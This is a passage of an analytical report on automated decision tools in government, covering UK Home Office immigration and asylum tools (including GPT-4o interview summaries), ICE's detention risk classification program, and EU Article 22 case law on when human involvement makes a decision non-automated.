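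Nobody in court raised the use of AI. Horvath's own lawyer doubts that AI was involved and thinks the adjudicator carelessly misread the many cases the government had supplied. The tribunal says it tells its members not to use AI when writing decisions. Justice Grant found it "completely unclear" where the quotation came from, but he did not need to know this to send the case back, because the tribunal had relied on a nonexistent authority for the central question it had to decide.

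## The United Kingdom: case recommendations and summaries in immigration and asylum

Like its Canadian counterpart, the Home Office says that people make its immigration decisions. Until 2020 it used a streaming tool to rate visa applications before officers examined them. Another program recommends which migrants officials should take action against. Since 2025 asylum officials have also had language-model software, first to search country information and later to summarise interviews.

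### The visa streaming tool

According to the Electronic Immigration Network, which publishes news on immigration law, the tool had three risk levels, red, amber and green, which depended partly on nationality. *The Hostile Office*, by the campaign group Migrants' Rights Network, says that people of some nationalities received immediate refusals because of a higher risk rating. If so, the Home Office was wrong to say that the tool only allocated applications. Testing the group's claim would require refusal figures for similar applicants who received different ratings.

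Any tool that rates nationalities partly on past refusals can also keep a country's risk rating high after the reason for it has gone. Suppose a department rates a nationality red if officers refused more than 20 per cent of its applicants the year before, and green otherwise. Officers refuse 10 per cent of applicants from green countries but 30 per cent of equally sound applicants from red ones, because they check those files more closely and find more to object to. One year an agency in a green country sells forged bank statements, and refusals there rise to 25 per cent, so the country turns red. The police then shut the agency down, and applicants are as honest as before. But officers now refuse 30 per cent of them, which keeps the country red every year after that.

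This loop can occur even if no officer is prejudiced and officers base each refusal on a real gap in the file. The department could break it by comparing countries only on files that officers had examined equally closely.

The Home Office gave up the tool in August 2020. Katie Schwarzmann's *The Computer Says So* (2024) cites an announcement of this by Foxglove, a technology litigation group that had sued over the tool. Because the Home Office withdrew the tool before judgment, no court decided whether rating applicants partly by nationality was lawful, or whether an officer's final decision would have made a difference.

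### Recommendations for enforcement

The Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases tool (IPIC) picks out migrants and recommends a decision or enforcement action. The Home Office released documents about it only after Privacy International, which campaigns against surveillance, had spent a year making freedom of information requests and complained to the regulator. Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* says the training materials mention recommendations about EU citizens' applications to stay, immigration bail conditions, and deportations, which officials call "returns". The tool processes data on people's detention, health and vulnerabilities, and on the movements of those made to wear GPS tags.

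IPIC has been running since 2019–2020, according to Eastern Eye (2024), and makes suggestions about children as well as adults. In late 2024 the Home Office was using it for removal cases among about 41,000 asylum seekers. The government defends IPIC on the grounds that it makes work more efficient by guiding caseworkers on which actions to take first.

The documents confirm that officials must explain rejecting a recommendation but not accepting one. They also have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. A participant in an earlier study feared that caseworkers using the benefits program Avola might face a similar burden, but in IPIC it is part of the design.

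Both rules may have innocent reasons. Explanations for rejections could help the department find faults in the tool, and an accepted recommendation may set off action that is hard to reverse. But an official with a backlog has an incentive to agree, and does not have to explain why. If a migrant later challenges the action, the file may show that the official accepted the recommendation but not what she considered. The Home Office could remove much of the imbalance by requiring a short reason either way, although this would use some of the time the tool is supposed to save.

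Privacy International worries that officials will "rubberstamp" recommendations. The documents show why officials might do this, but not how often it happens. A high acceptance rate would not prove rubberstamping, because officials would also accept most recommendations if most were good. A better test would be to give some officials the same cases without the recommendations and compare their decisions with those of officials who saw them. On the evidence so far, IPIC is a decision support tool, since officials can reject its recommendations, but some of their decisions may be human in name only.

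The people affected cannot help, because the Home Office does not tell them that the tool exists or how it uses their data, according to Privacy International. Schwarzmann, a lawyer who represents migrants, wrote in 2024 that none of her clients had ever been notified that such a tool had been used in their cases.

The underlying records can be wrong. Privacy International says that officials' records have listed thousands of people with incorrect names, photographs or immigration status. Suppose a man has permission to stay, but his record lists it as expired and IPIC recommends him for removal. The recommendation will look right to a conscientious official who checks it against the same record. The man could correct the mistake by producing a letter, but only if someone told him that the record had put him at risk.

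The Home Office argues that migrants who knew more about the tool would submit false information to get a better result. That is a reasonable worry about the exact rules, but Privacy International points out that it had asked for the kinds of decision on which IPIC makes recommendations, which would be much less useful to someone trying to cheat. The UK's information regulator, the ICO, still decided that the department could withhold the remaining passages under an exemption for the operation of immigration controls. The ruling did not settle whether the tool complied with data protection law.

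In August 2025, Privacy International (2025) filed a formal complaint with the regulator about IPIC and a program for reviewing electronic tags, arguing that migrants appear to be subject to automated decisions without adequate human review. In October 2026, the Open Rights Group, a digital rights campaign group, listed IPIC among the tools on trial or in use.

### How the Home Office tested its asylum tools

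An asylum interview can produce a transcript of 50 pages or more. The Asylum Case Summarisation tool condenses the transcript into a short document. The Asylum Policy Search tool searches the department's country notes to answer officials' questions about conditions in a claimant's country. Both use GPT-4o, a language model that the American company OpenAI released in 2024.

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes a pilot of each tool. Each pilot ran in two offices that happened to be available, where some officials used the tool and others worked as usual.

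| | Interview summaries | Country information search |
|---|---|---|
| Period in 2024 | May–June and September–October | October–December |
| Officials with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Officials without it | 15 in each phase | 30 |
| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Survey responses used | 26 | 39 |
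| Users who would continue with it | 65% | 54% |

The 23 minutes saved per transcript were a 32 per cent reduction, which implies that reviewing one took about 49 minutes instead of 72. The search tool saved about 12 minutes before the interview and 25 while officials wrote the decision. Participants recorded these times themselves. Nothing in the evaluation indicates that the department assigned participants to the groups at random, so part of the difference could come from who was in each group.

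Technical specialists read every summary before an official could use it. They judged 9 per cent to be inaccurate or missing information and removed them, and officials handled those cases in the ordinary way. This protected the claimants in the pilot, but the department never learned what officials do when they receive a faulty summary. The time saving also excludes the time the specialists spent checking. The results would be a better guide to ordinary use if the Home Office had kept specialists to check every summary after the pilot.

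Six of the survey's 26 respondents (23 per cent) were not fully confident in the summaries. Most respondents said the summary helped them understand a case quickly, but only 42 per cent thought it contained the right amount of information. A second survey got only six replies, and the department left it out. Users of the search tool were somewhat happier with its content, reporting that it gave them enough information and references for 82 per cent of queries. Of those surveyed, 79 per cent were confident that it represented the country notes accurately.

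The Home Office tried to measure the quality of decisions by having reviewers check a sample from each group. They upheld similar proportions, so the department concluded that the tools had neither improved nor harmed decisions. But the evaluation does not report how many decisions they checked or what proportion they upheld. Even a review of every case in the summary pilot could have missed a serious problem. If 10 per cent of the 95 decisions made without the tool were poor, and 15 per cent of the 334 made with it, chance could easily explain the difference. The evaluation describes the pilots as small and recommends continuous monitoring and a fuller evaluation after deployment.

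None of the officials interviewed thought a summary had influenced a decision. They may be right, but they could hardly have known if a summary had influenced them by leaving something out.

### Why a missing fact is harder to catch than a wrong one

Suppose a journalist tells her interviewer that the police questioned her in 2023 and, after she fled, came looking for her at her mother's house. If the summary gives the date of the questioning as 2013, an official may notice that it does not fit the rest of the story. But if the summary leaves out the visit to her mother's house, the story still makes sense, and nothing in it would prompt the official to look for the missing visit. The story is weaker, though, because it now seems that the police lost interest in her and that she could go home safely.

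The pilot's summaries did not give the transcript page for each statement, because the designers wanted to keep the tool simple. Some officials complained that this reduced the time they saved. Page references would make wrong statements easier to check, but they would be little help to the journalist, because a summary cannot include a reference for a visit it doesn't mention.

Officials can make up for omissions in a summary by reading the transcript. Home Office minister Alex Norris (2026), in *Asylum*, a written answer to Parliament, said that officials must read all the evidence and case notes before they decide a claim, and that quality checks assess whether they have considered every supporting document. Alsherif and Deen (2026), in *AI in Asylum Decisions*, object that caseworkers do not have to check the tools' output against the original material. Alsherif works for the Open Rights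 Group, which wants the tools suspended. Both statements can be true, because an official can read the full transcript without comparing it with the summary.

Much depends on whether the official reads the transcript or the summary first. If she has already read the transcript, she can use the summary as a refresher before writing the decision, as some pilot users described, and she may well remember the visit to the mother's house. If she starts with the summary, she may read the transcript mainly to confirm the summary's points. The Home Office's rule permits both, and the tool saves time only to the extent that officials spend less time on the transcript.

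The journalist would notice the omission immediately, but claimants cannot see or correct the summaries of their own interviews. If the Home Office refuses her claim, she can compare the refusal letter with the transcript and argue that the official ignored the visit. She could not tell whether the official thought the visit unimportant, forgot it, or relied on a summary that left it out. Even if she won her appeal, the department might not learn that the tool had left out the visit and may be leaving similar facts out of other people's summaries.

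If the search tool regularly leaves out a passage about the treatment of a religious minority, officials could miss the same danger in many claims. The Home Office says officials need to open the full country note. This would protect claimants if officials read the relevant part and not just the sentences the tool pointed them to.

### What happened after the pilots

The Home Office gave the search tool to all asylum decision-makers from July 2025. It had planned to introduce the summary tool fully in the new year, and that tool became operational on 27 April 2026. Between those dates, the legal opinion commissioned by the Open Rights Group concluded that using the tools was likely to be unlawful. The Electronic Immigration Network quotes its central point, that the tools "create new text for the Decision-Maker to consider" instead of just organising the sources. The opinion also raised a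 possible breach of data protection law if claimants have no chance to correct inaccurate summaries of their personal data. A claimant could use these arguments in court, but the opinion does not bind the Home Office.

Open Rights Group published *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* on 12 October 2026, after a six-month investigation. The group campaigns for a ban on AI in immigration decisions, and in the report's subtitle it accuses the Home Office of incompetence. But the report's evidence deserves more weight than its tone might suggest, because it comes largely from the Home Office itself, in answers to MPs, two ministers' letters and six responses to freedom of information requests.

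Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports that Home Office experts sampled 203 summaries in live use between April and July 2026. The experts failed 22 per cent at the first stage and 30 of the 56 they examined at the second. The Open Rights Group says the live failure rates of 22 and 15 per cent are significantly higher than the pilot's 9 per cent.

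It is unclear how the two stages fit together and what counted as a fail. If the second stage was a recheck that replaced the first result, 30 of the 203 summaries failed, which matches the group's figure of 15 per cent. If those 30 were in addition to the roughly 45 that failed at the first stage, about 75 failed, or 37 per cent. Both figures are worse than the pilot's, but the experts may have been stricter than the pilot's specialists or may have chosen summaries that looked doubtful. A failed summary also need not lead to a wrong decision if the official reads the transcript properly.

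The group estimates that the Home Office processed 70,000 cases in those months, so the experts checked about 0.3 per cent of the summaries. If even the lower failure rate held for all 70,000, officials would have received some 10,500 summaries that were not fit for use. A random sample of 203 can still give a fair idea of the overall error rate. The check's main weakness is that it does nothing for claimants whose summaries nobody sampled. In the pilot, by contrast, specialists had removed the bad summaries before anyone could rely on them.

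The group's own failure rates for the summaries come from a Home Office check, so the report goes too far in claiming that the summaries have no quality assurance at all. Its criticism of the search tool is harder to answer. In April, Norris told Parliament that experts were still testing it and that officials could report errors to a dedicated inbox. By August the minister responsible for asylum, Anna Turley, had confirmed that the testing had stopped. Officials can report the mistakes they notice, but the inbox will receive few reports of passages the tool left out.

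The Open Rights Group also questions whether the tools have made the asylum system faster. The average monthly number of initial decisions since April 2026 was about 42 per cent lower than in the same period of 2025, and the average time between interview and decision was 29 per cent longer. Staffing, policy and the mix of cases may also have changed, so these figures do not show that the tools slowed decisions. But saving minutes on each case, such as 23 minutes on a transcript, was not enough to speed up decisions overall.

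### What the Home Office discloses

The Department for Work and Pensions has entered its advances model in the government's transparency register, but the Home Office has not registered either asylum tool. The Home Office has released its data protection assessments only with passages blacked out. It says it has completed equality assessments, but Alsherif and Deen say it has not published them. It admitted that it had not followed the government's AI Playbook, a guide to using AI safely, and referred to the projects' pilots to explain why. The Playbook appeared in February 2025, after the pilots but before either tool was fully introduced, so the pilots do not explain why the Home Office did not apply it later.

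The Home Office has also refused to publish the prompt, the model's written instructions for summarising an interview. The prompt could affect which facts the summary includes. For example, a model instructed to concentrate on the main reason for a claim might omit a secondary one, such as a threat to the claimant's family. Publishing the prompt would let lawyers and doctors who work with refugees suggest what every summary should include. A claimant would find it difficult to exploit the published prompt, because she would still have to give a convincing account in the interview.

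A second, broader Open Rights Group report, Chiusi's *Automated Discrimination* (2026), appeared on 27 October. It covers tools that estimate asylum seekers' ages and search new arrivals' phones, as well as border surveillance. Chiusi concludes that the systems operate "in near-total secrecy" and blames an ideology that treats migration as a technical problem. Pete Wishart, an MP who wrote a foreword, makes a narrower criticism that does not depend on that view. He says in Open Rights Group's *AI being embedded across immigration system in ‘near total secrecy’* that an asylum seeker who suspects a mistake by an AI system must be able to find out that officials used it and to challenge its output.

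The Home Office replied that AI does not replace human decisions and that trained specialists decide asylum claims, according to UA.News' *ORG says AI is being secretly used by the UK Home Office*, which relays a *Guardian* report. The department also said it regularly evaluates the tools and plans to publish updated results. Those results would be more informative than the pilot's if they counted omissions separately from false statements and showed how often officials noticed either before deciding a claim. Both asylum tools were still in use in October 2026, and the Home Office had no plans for an independent audit.

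## The United States: a detention risk tool that stopped recommending release

Like the Home Office, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has used software to advise officials, in this case on whether to detain people during their deportation cases. A supervisor made the final decision. ICE changed the rules of the program, called the Risk Classification Assessment, several times, and from 2017 it could no longer recommend release. In New York, ICE then detained almost everyone it arrested, including people the program rated as low risk.

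Congress requires ICE to detain some migrants, such as those facing deportation for certain crimes. ICE can release others under supervision or on bond, a sum of money that secures their return for hearings. Immigration detention is civil and not meant as punishment, so the Supreme Court has accepted it as a way to stop people from fleeing or endangering the public. The program was supposed to measure these two risks.

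### How the program scored people

ICE introduced the program nationwide between November 2012 and January 2013. Evans and Koulish (2020), in *Manipulating Risk*, published the program's scoring rules after more than six years of requests and litigation. They want the whole detention system dismantled, but their account of the rules comes from ICE's manuals, memos and scoring sheets.

An ICE officer first recorded any special vulnerability, such as serious illness or pregnancy, and the program checked whether the law required detention. It then scored danger to the public, mostly from criminal records. The offence that led to the arrest added 2 points if it was minor and 7 if it was of the most serious kind. Older convictions generally counted less. The officer gathered most of the information on flight risk in an interview. A history of returning home under threat of deportation raised the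 flight-risk score, while family, a stable address and property lowered it.

Suppose police stop a man for driving without a licence, and he was convicted of the same offence three years ago. Under the 2012 rules he gets 2 points for each offence, and a total of 4 counts as low danger. He lives with his family (−1), has a child who is a US citizen (−2), has been at the same address for years (−1) and owns his house (−1). His flight score of −5 is just enough to count as low, and the program recommends release.

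The program combined the two ratings into a recommendation. It used the following rules for most people whose detention was optional and who had no recorded vulnerability.

| Danger | Flight risk | From 2012 | From January 2014 | From February 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Release | Release | Release |
| Low | Medium | Supervisor decides | Release | Supervisor decides |
| Low | High | Bond | Supervisor decides | Supervisor decides |
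| Medium | Low | Supervisor decides | Supervisor decides | Supervisor decides |
| Medium | Medium | Supervisor decides | Supervisor decides | Detain without bond |
| Medium | High | Bond | Bond | Detain without bond |
| High | Low | Bond | Bond | Detain without bond |
| High | Medium | Bond | Detain without bond | Detain without bond |
| High | High | Bond | Detain without bond | Detain without bond |

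The officer could agree or disagree with the recommendation, and a supervisor then decided. The supervisor saw the two risk ratings but did not have to look at the facts behind them. She had to explain overriding a recommendation, but when the program made none and left the decision to her, she could detain someone and there was no override to explain.

ICE did not show the results to the detained person, their lawyer or the immigration judge who might later review the detention, so errors were hard to find. The program classified people facing deportation for violating a protection order as subject to mandatory detention, although Congress had not required detention on that ground. Evans and Koulish think the mistake may have affected thousands of people.

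### Changing the rules to match the overrides

In February 2013 supervisors were overriding 25 per cent of recommendations. Most often, they wanted to hold people in expedited removal, a fast-track form of deportation, without bond when the program had recommended it. The second most common reason was drink-driving. In roughly 30 per cent of cases involving a drink-driving charge or conviction, supervisors changed a recommendation of bond to detention without bond. Some field offices never offered bond to anyone with such a record.

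These overrides mostly made the outcome harsher. In early national figures, the program recommended detention without bond for 47 per cent of people, while supervisors imposed it on 76 per cent. But supervisors also released 10 per cent of people, although the program recommended release for only 0.8 per cent, so it had not recommended release for more than nine in ten of the people they released.

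ICE responded by changing the program in January 2014. According to a memo, the changes would bring the scores closer to the decisions staff were already making and reduce the need for overrides. ICE lowered the maximum score for low danger from 4 points to 3, so the unlicensed driver became a medium danger and the program left his case to the supervisor. ICE also gave more credit for family and community ties, which made a low flight-risk rating easier to get.

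Frequent overrides can be a good reason to change a program, because staff may know something the score leaves out. To find out whether they did, ICE would have had to check how often people it released missed hearings or committed crimes. Evans and Koulish asked for the evidence behind the risk factors and received none. A lower override rate after such changes would not show that the program had become more accurate, since ICE had changed the program's recommendations to match what supervisors already did.

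In February 2015 ICE rewrote the rules again to follow President Obama's new priorities for deportation. Entering the country without permission after 1 January 2014 now added 14 points to the flight score, and 9 points were enough for a high rating. Family, a home and other ties could take off at most 6 points, so someone who had entered this way could not score below 8, a medium rating. ICE also removed bond from the possible recommendations. The new rules were more lenient on ordinary traffic offences, which now scored nothing, and the unlicensed driver would again have got a recommendation of release if he had arrived before 2014.

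The tool stopped recommending release in 2017. Reuters revealed the change in 2018, and ABA Journal's *ICE risk assessment tool now only recommends 'detain'* quotes the Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department, as saying it made the change to match an executive order. President Trump's order had called for an end to "catch and release". An ICE spokesman said staff could override the program, according to a Reuters passage quoted by The Daily Dot.

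According to Vice's *ICE Modified Its Risk Assessment Software So It Automatically Recommends Detention*, ICE also said in 2018 that the program could still give advice on bond. This conflicts with the scoring rules, which had dropped bond three years earlier. If the rules are more accurate than ICE's statement, the program could only recommend detention without bond or leave the decision to a supervisor.

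### Release rates in New York

The New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU) obtained data on individual cases through another lawsuit. David Hausman, then a doctoral student at Stanford, analysed the decisions of ICE's New York office for a class action, *Velesaca v. Decker*. The figures appear in Judge Hellerstein's May 2020 opinion in that case, which is also called *Velesaca v. Wolf*.

| New York decisions | January 2013 to 5 June 2017 | 6 June 2017 to September 2019 |
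|---|---|---|
| Everyone: released | 16% | Under 2% |
| Everyone: bond set | 13% | Under 0.1% |
| Low-risk people: released | 40% | 3% |
| Low-risk people: bond set | 7% | 1% |
| Low-risk people: held without bond | 53% | 96% |

The low-risk group consists of people the program rated low for both danger and flight. There were 874 of them in the earlier period and 322 in the later one. Even before the change, New York held more than half of this group without bond.

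ICE denied having a policy against release. It argued that a supervisor made the final decision after using the program, and called this "the hallmark of a discretionary, individualized decision". It also said that the program was leaving more cases to supervisors and that officers were departing from its recommendations more often. ICE added that 2,108 of the office's 2,477 arrests in the 2019 fiscal year involved people with criminal convictions or pending charges.

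Hellerstein was not persuaded, because who made the final decision did not explain why releases had collapsed. He wrote that the agency "cannot credibly dispute that which its own data strongly shows". ICE had not claimed that the people it arrested suddenly became more likely to have criminal records in 2017, and the evidence showed more arrests of people without one.

He granted a preliminary injunction, so he found only that the plaintiffs were likely to prove the policy existed. The injunction barred the New York office from applying stricter practices than it had used before 6 June 2017, but did not require ICE to restore the program's old recommendations.

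ICE had also argued that detained people could ask an immigration judge for release. The plaintiffs said such a hearing might be weeks or months away, and that judges granted bond to about 40 per cent of those who had one. Hellerstein held that a later hearing could not make up for time already spent in detention. One person's appeal was also unlikely to end a policy that affected everyone the office arrested.

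### Whether the program caused the fall

The Intercept (2020) blamed the program, describing it as rigged to provide only one solution. Koulish's own work blames the officers more. *Disappearance of Discretionary Detention* argues that they manipulated the tool by subjecting low-risk people to blanket detention, and Koulish and Evans (2021), in *Punishing With Impunity*, conclude that officers' punitive use of detention defeated attempts at reform from above.

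The New York figures mostly support the second view. Under the 2015 rules, the program recommended release mainly for people with two low ratings, so removing that recommendation directly affected only a small group. In the period before June 2017, the office released or set bond for 3,946 people, only 409 of whom had two low ratings. After that date, the office also stopped releasing nearly everyone else.

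The program also kept rating people as low risk. Supervisors could see those ratings but still held 310 of the 322 low-risk people without bond. Automation bias doesn't explain this well, because a supervisor who trusted the ratings would have had good reason to release these people. The department's statement about the executive order suggests that the new rules and the officers' conduct both resulted from the administration's policy.

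The program probably still made some difference. The court put New York's release rate, including bond, at around 40 per cent in 2013 and 2014. The rate averaged 29 per cent over the whole period to June 2017, so it must have dropped before the 2017 change, perhaps partly because the program stopped recommending bond in 2015. Obama's new priorities may also have changed whom ICE arrested. After 2017, a supervisor who wanted to release someone could not cite a recommendation to do so, and might have to explain overriding the program.

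Comparing New York with other field offices could separate these causes, because all the offices used the same program. If other offices kept releasing low-risk people after June 2017, the New York office's own policy would explain most of the fall there. If releases fell equally everywhere, the cause could be either the program or a national policy.

Mandatory detention also limited what a better program could have achieved. The American Immigration Council's *ICE's Computerized Detention Decision-Maker Can't Work Because of Mandatory Detention Laws* (2015) made this argument before the tool stopped recommending release, noting that ICE detained 80 per cent of the people it arrested in the 2013 fiscal year.

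### The settlement and later detention policy

The parties settled in March 2022. ICE still disputed the allegations, as NYCLU's *Stipulation and Order of Dismissal and Settlement* (2022) records. The settlement required ICE's New York office to weigh several factors in each case before deciding on detention, for about three years, according to Documented's *Settlement Forces ICE to Justify Detaining Immigrants with Disabilities* (2022).

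In March 2025 the plaintiffs' lawyers went back to court, alleging that the office had released one person and offered bond to nobody between January 2024 and February 2025, a detention rate of 99.8 per cent (Immigration Policy Tracking Project, *Reported*, 2025). President Biden was in office for most of that time, so a change of president had not been enough to restore releases in New York.

Hellerstein later found that ICE was violating the settlement, Newsday reports. He ordered the office to comply and kept it under monitoring until it did, according to *Federal Judge Orders ICE to Follow the Law*, a statement by The Bronx Defenders, one of the groups that brought the case. The monitoring may protect detained people better than the supervisor's signature did, because an office's release rate reveals a blanket policy even when each file contains a separate decision.

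It is unclear whether ICE still uses the Risk Classification Assessment in 2026 and, if so, under what rules. Other policies have meanwhile made individual assessments less important. In May 2025 ICE began re-arresting people the government had released after finding them neither dangerous nor likely to flee. A federal judge blocked the practice across ICE's San Francisco region, which includes Northern and Central California and Hawaii, according to the ACLU of Northern California, a civil liberties group.

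The government has also applied a stricter part of immigration law to people already living in the country. In a case published by FindLaw, a man who went to court in October 2025 argued that officials had wrongly classified him as an "applicant for admission", which made his detention mandatory, and that the ordinary rules entitled him to a bond hearing. Under the government's classification, ICE could hold him without considering whether he was dangerous or likely to flee, and a low risk score would not entitle him to bond.

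## European data protection and AI law: when human involvement counts

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the main privacy law in the European Union (EU), restricts important decisions that software makes alone. The restriction does not apply if officials take a real part in the decision, which gives authorities a reason to say that they do. The EU's newer AI Act covers many of the same tools even when an official makes the final decision.

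### The elements of Article 22

Rijo (2026) explains in *Explaining automated decision-making* that Article 22 applies only if three conditions are met: there must be a decision, it must be made by automated processing alone, and it must change the person's legal position or affect them in a similarly significant way. Refusing someone a social benefit has a legal effect. What counts as similarly significant is less clear, but the regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

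Article 22 of the GDPR describes a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects, and lawyers long disagreed about whether people had to invoke it. The EU's Court of Justice has since held that it is a prohibition in principle. In *Another View on Article 22 GDPR*, Mike (2026) regards that ruling as settling the debate. The protection therefore applies even to claimants who have never heard of Article 22.

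There are three exceptions: a contract that makes the automated decision necessary, the person's explicit consent, and a national or EU law that authorises the decision. A benefits office will usually need the third. Germany's social security code, for example, lets authorities issue fully automated decisions when nothing in the case requires an official's attention. Any such law must include safeguards. According to the Court of Justice, these include measures to reduce errors and prevent discrimination, and at least a right for people to obtain human intervention, present their case and contest the decision. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data, such as health, religion or ethnicity. If Michigan had run MiDAS in the EU, it would have needed a law that authorised automated fraud findings and gave the accused these protections.

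Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities issued in 2017, a department can't avoid the article by adding a token human step, such as having someone click a button. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

An authority can meet one part of this test and fail another. HMRC's temporary staff signed the Child Benefit suspensions but were not trained to read employment records. ICE's supervisors could release people but did not have to look at the facts behind the risk ratings. Neither arrangement would easily satisfy the guidelines.

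### The SCHUFA judgment

In December 2023 the Court of Justice made it harder to argue that a process falls outside the rules on automated decisions because a person makes the final decision. A lender had refused a loan to an applicant, known as OQ, after receiving a poor rating from SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. OQ asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA described its method only in general terms, citing trade secrecy, and said that its customers made the decisions.

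The Court applied the three conditions to the score rather than to the lender's refusal, which a loan officer's involvement might have kept outside Article 22. It held that "decision" is broad enough to include calculating the probability that someone will repay. SCHUFA's software produced the score automatically, which met the second condition. The score also affected the applicant significantly, because lenders refused the loan in almost every case where the score was too low. A score can therefore be an automated decision itself if the recipient "draws strongly" on it.

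The Court was worried about a loophole. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, because it had not made one. The lender could not explain the score either, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

The judgment means that public officials cannot avoid Article 22 just by signing a refusal. Suppose two branches of a benefits office each have 100 claims with a high risk score, and officials refuse 97 in the first branch and 40 in the second. If the officials in the first branch are following the score, the score is probably the decision, even though a person signed all 97 refusals. In the second branch, the score seems to be one consideration among several.

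The Court did not set a percentage, and a high one does not prove that officials depend on the score. The 97 claims may have been so plainly invalid that the officials would have refused them without seeing a score. The test is how much officials depend on the score, regardless of its accuracy, so even an accurate score can fall under Article 22 if they follow it automatically. This seems reasonable, since claimants need the safeguards most where the software most affects the result.

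Some people in public administration saw the ruling as a serious obstacle. A 2025 presentation from NEGZ, a German e-government network, is titled *Art. 22 DSGVO als Show-Stopper für KI in der Verwaltung* ("Article 22 GDPR as a show-stopper for AI in public administration"). It discusses the SCHUFA case alongside a dispute about Austrian job centres.

### The Austrian job-centre algorithm

In 2016, Austria's Public Employment Service, the AMS, began work on AMAS, a program that estimated an unemployed person's chance of finding work. It used the person's age group, sex, nationality group, education, health limitations, caring duties, occupation, work history and time registered with the service, as well as the state of the local job market. It then placed the person in a group with high, medium or low prospects. It had no data on motivation, debts, addictions or housing. These details come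 from *Ro 2021/04/0010-11* (2023), a judgment of Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof.

The group mattered because the AMS planned to spend most on people with medium prospects. People with low prospects could still use 90 to 95 per cent of the support measures, but not the expensive specialised training, according to PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*. An adviser would discuss the result with the jobseeker and make the final choice of group.

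The AMS piloted the program from late 2018 and planned to make it compulsory for advisers on 1 January 2021. In August 2020 Austria's data protection authority banned the program from that date unless a suitable legal basis existed by then. The authority accepted that internal guidelines gave advisers the final decision. But it argued that outsiders could not enforce those guidelines against the AMS, and that some advisers might rely on the score alone.

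In December 2020 the Federal Administrative Court, the first court to hear the case, overturned the ban. It read Article 22 as covering only decisions made without any human intervention. The authority had warned that shorter interviews could lead advisers to adopt the score routinely. The court replied that this concerned how the AMS policed the use of the program, not whether the program was lawful.

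The Verwaltungsgerichtshof set that ruling aside two weeks after the SCHUFA judgment. It agreed that the AMS had a sufficient general legal basis for processing jobseekers' data, but did not accept that the adviser's final say took the program outside Article 22. The lender in the SCHUFA case had also had the final say. The judges wrote that training and guidelines might show that advisers did not rely solely on the score, but that the score could still be decisive. The lower court had not established what other factors advisers considered or how much weight they gave them, so it had to reexamine the case. If the score was decisive, the AMS would need a law permitting automated decisions, and the employment service statute contained no such provision.

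The judgment extended the SCHUFA reasoning from a score that passes between two companies to a score used inside one agency. One of the Court of Justice's reasons does not fit this situation well, because an agency that runs its own program can explain how it works. The other reason still applies, because an authority could escape Article 22 just as easily by having a program produce the score and one of its own officials sign the decision.

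On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court ruled for the AMS a second time. It found that advisers always interviewed the jobseeker first and were "authorized or even obliged to deviate" from the calculated value. Advisers could see an explanation of each classification and ask a specialist in their office to check it. The program could not overwrite an adviser's correction. The AMS monitored how often advisers made corrections so it could step in if they were accepting the results routinely. Each office also had an ombudsman for complaints.

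These are much better conditions than officials had in most of the other systems. They show that advisers could disagree, but not how often they did. Advisers with the same training, rules and ombudsman could have changed 2 per cent of the classifications or 20 per cent. The data protection authority had cited expert reports that people tend to adopt algorithmic recommendations. The court answered that there were "no indications" that advisers would treat the score as decisive. Figures on how often advisers changed classifications in the pilot, by office and by group, would have been stronger evidence.

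Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) says that no ordinary appeal was possible, though the authority could still attempt an extraordinary one. It also says that the ruling supports the program's continued use, but the AMS had already deleted everything connected with the program in autumn 2020, including development work worth about €2.5 million. The head of the AMS said the service would not revive the project, as VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports.

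A later case limits how far people can rely on the SCHUFA ruling. A man had asked a credit agency for information about its scoring after a mail-order company looked up his score. In June 2026 the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026) held that he had to show an actual decision about him that relied heavily on the score, not just that the score might have influenced one. A benefit claimant could face the same difficulty, because usually only the benefits agency knows whether a score influenced her case.

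### Decisions made in several stages

Many systems do not give the official a score to follow. Binns and Veale, writing two years before the SCHUFA judgment, explained why Article 22 fits such processes badly. One difficulty is that software may decide some people's cases alone. If staff review 95 per cent of an agency's cases, the people in the other 5 per cent still receive a solely automated decision. Article 22 protects individuals, so a high overall rate of review does not take away their protection.

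It may also be unclear which step is the decision. The Dutch childcare benefit reviewers never saw the risk score, so their final decisions could hardly draw strongly on it. But the model's selection could delay a new applicant's first payment by months. If the selection counts as a decision, it was fully automated, and the remaining question is whether the wait was serious enough. A court could accept this argument after SCHUFA, since "decision" now has a broad meaning. The court would still have to treat a delay as similar to a refusal, and the harm from a delay would depend on the family's finances, such as whether it could still pay the rent.

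Binns and Veale also ask whether a step's significance depends on its potential effects on people or only on its actual effect on the person complaining. Suppose Canada's visa triage system were subject to the GDPR. An applicant it does not approve automatically has lost the chance of a quick approval, but the software has not refused her. If only actual effects count, she would probably fall outside Article 22, even if officers later refused her after a hurried review.

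They doubted that courts could find an interpretation that was clear and fair in all such cases. Palmiotto goes further and proposes moving beyond the concept of an automated decision. She would classify systems by what they do and then ask which rights each type affects. This would cover suspicion scores and queues without anyone first having to prove that they decided anything. It would not by itself give anyone a remedy, because a claimant still needs a rule that the authority has broken.

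### The attempt to amend Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The draft set out when solely automated decisions are allowed, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. The three exceptions remained, but a company could rely on the contract exception even where a human could have taken the decision.

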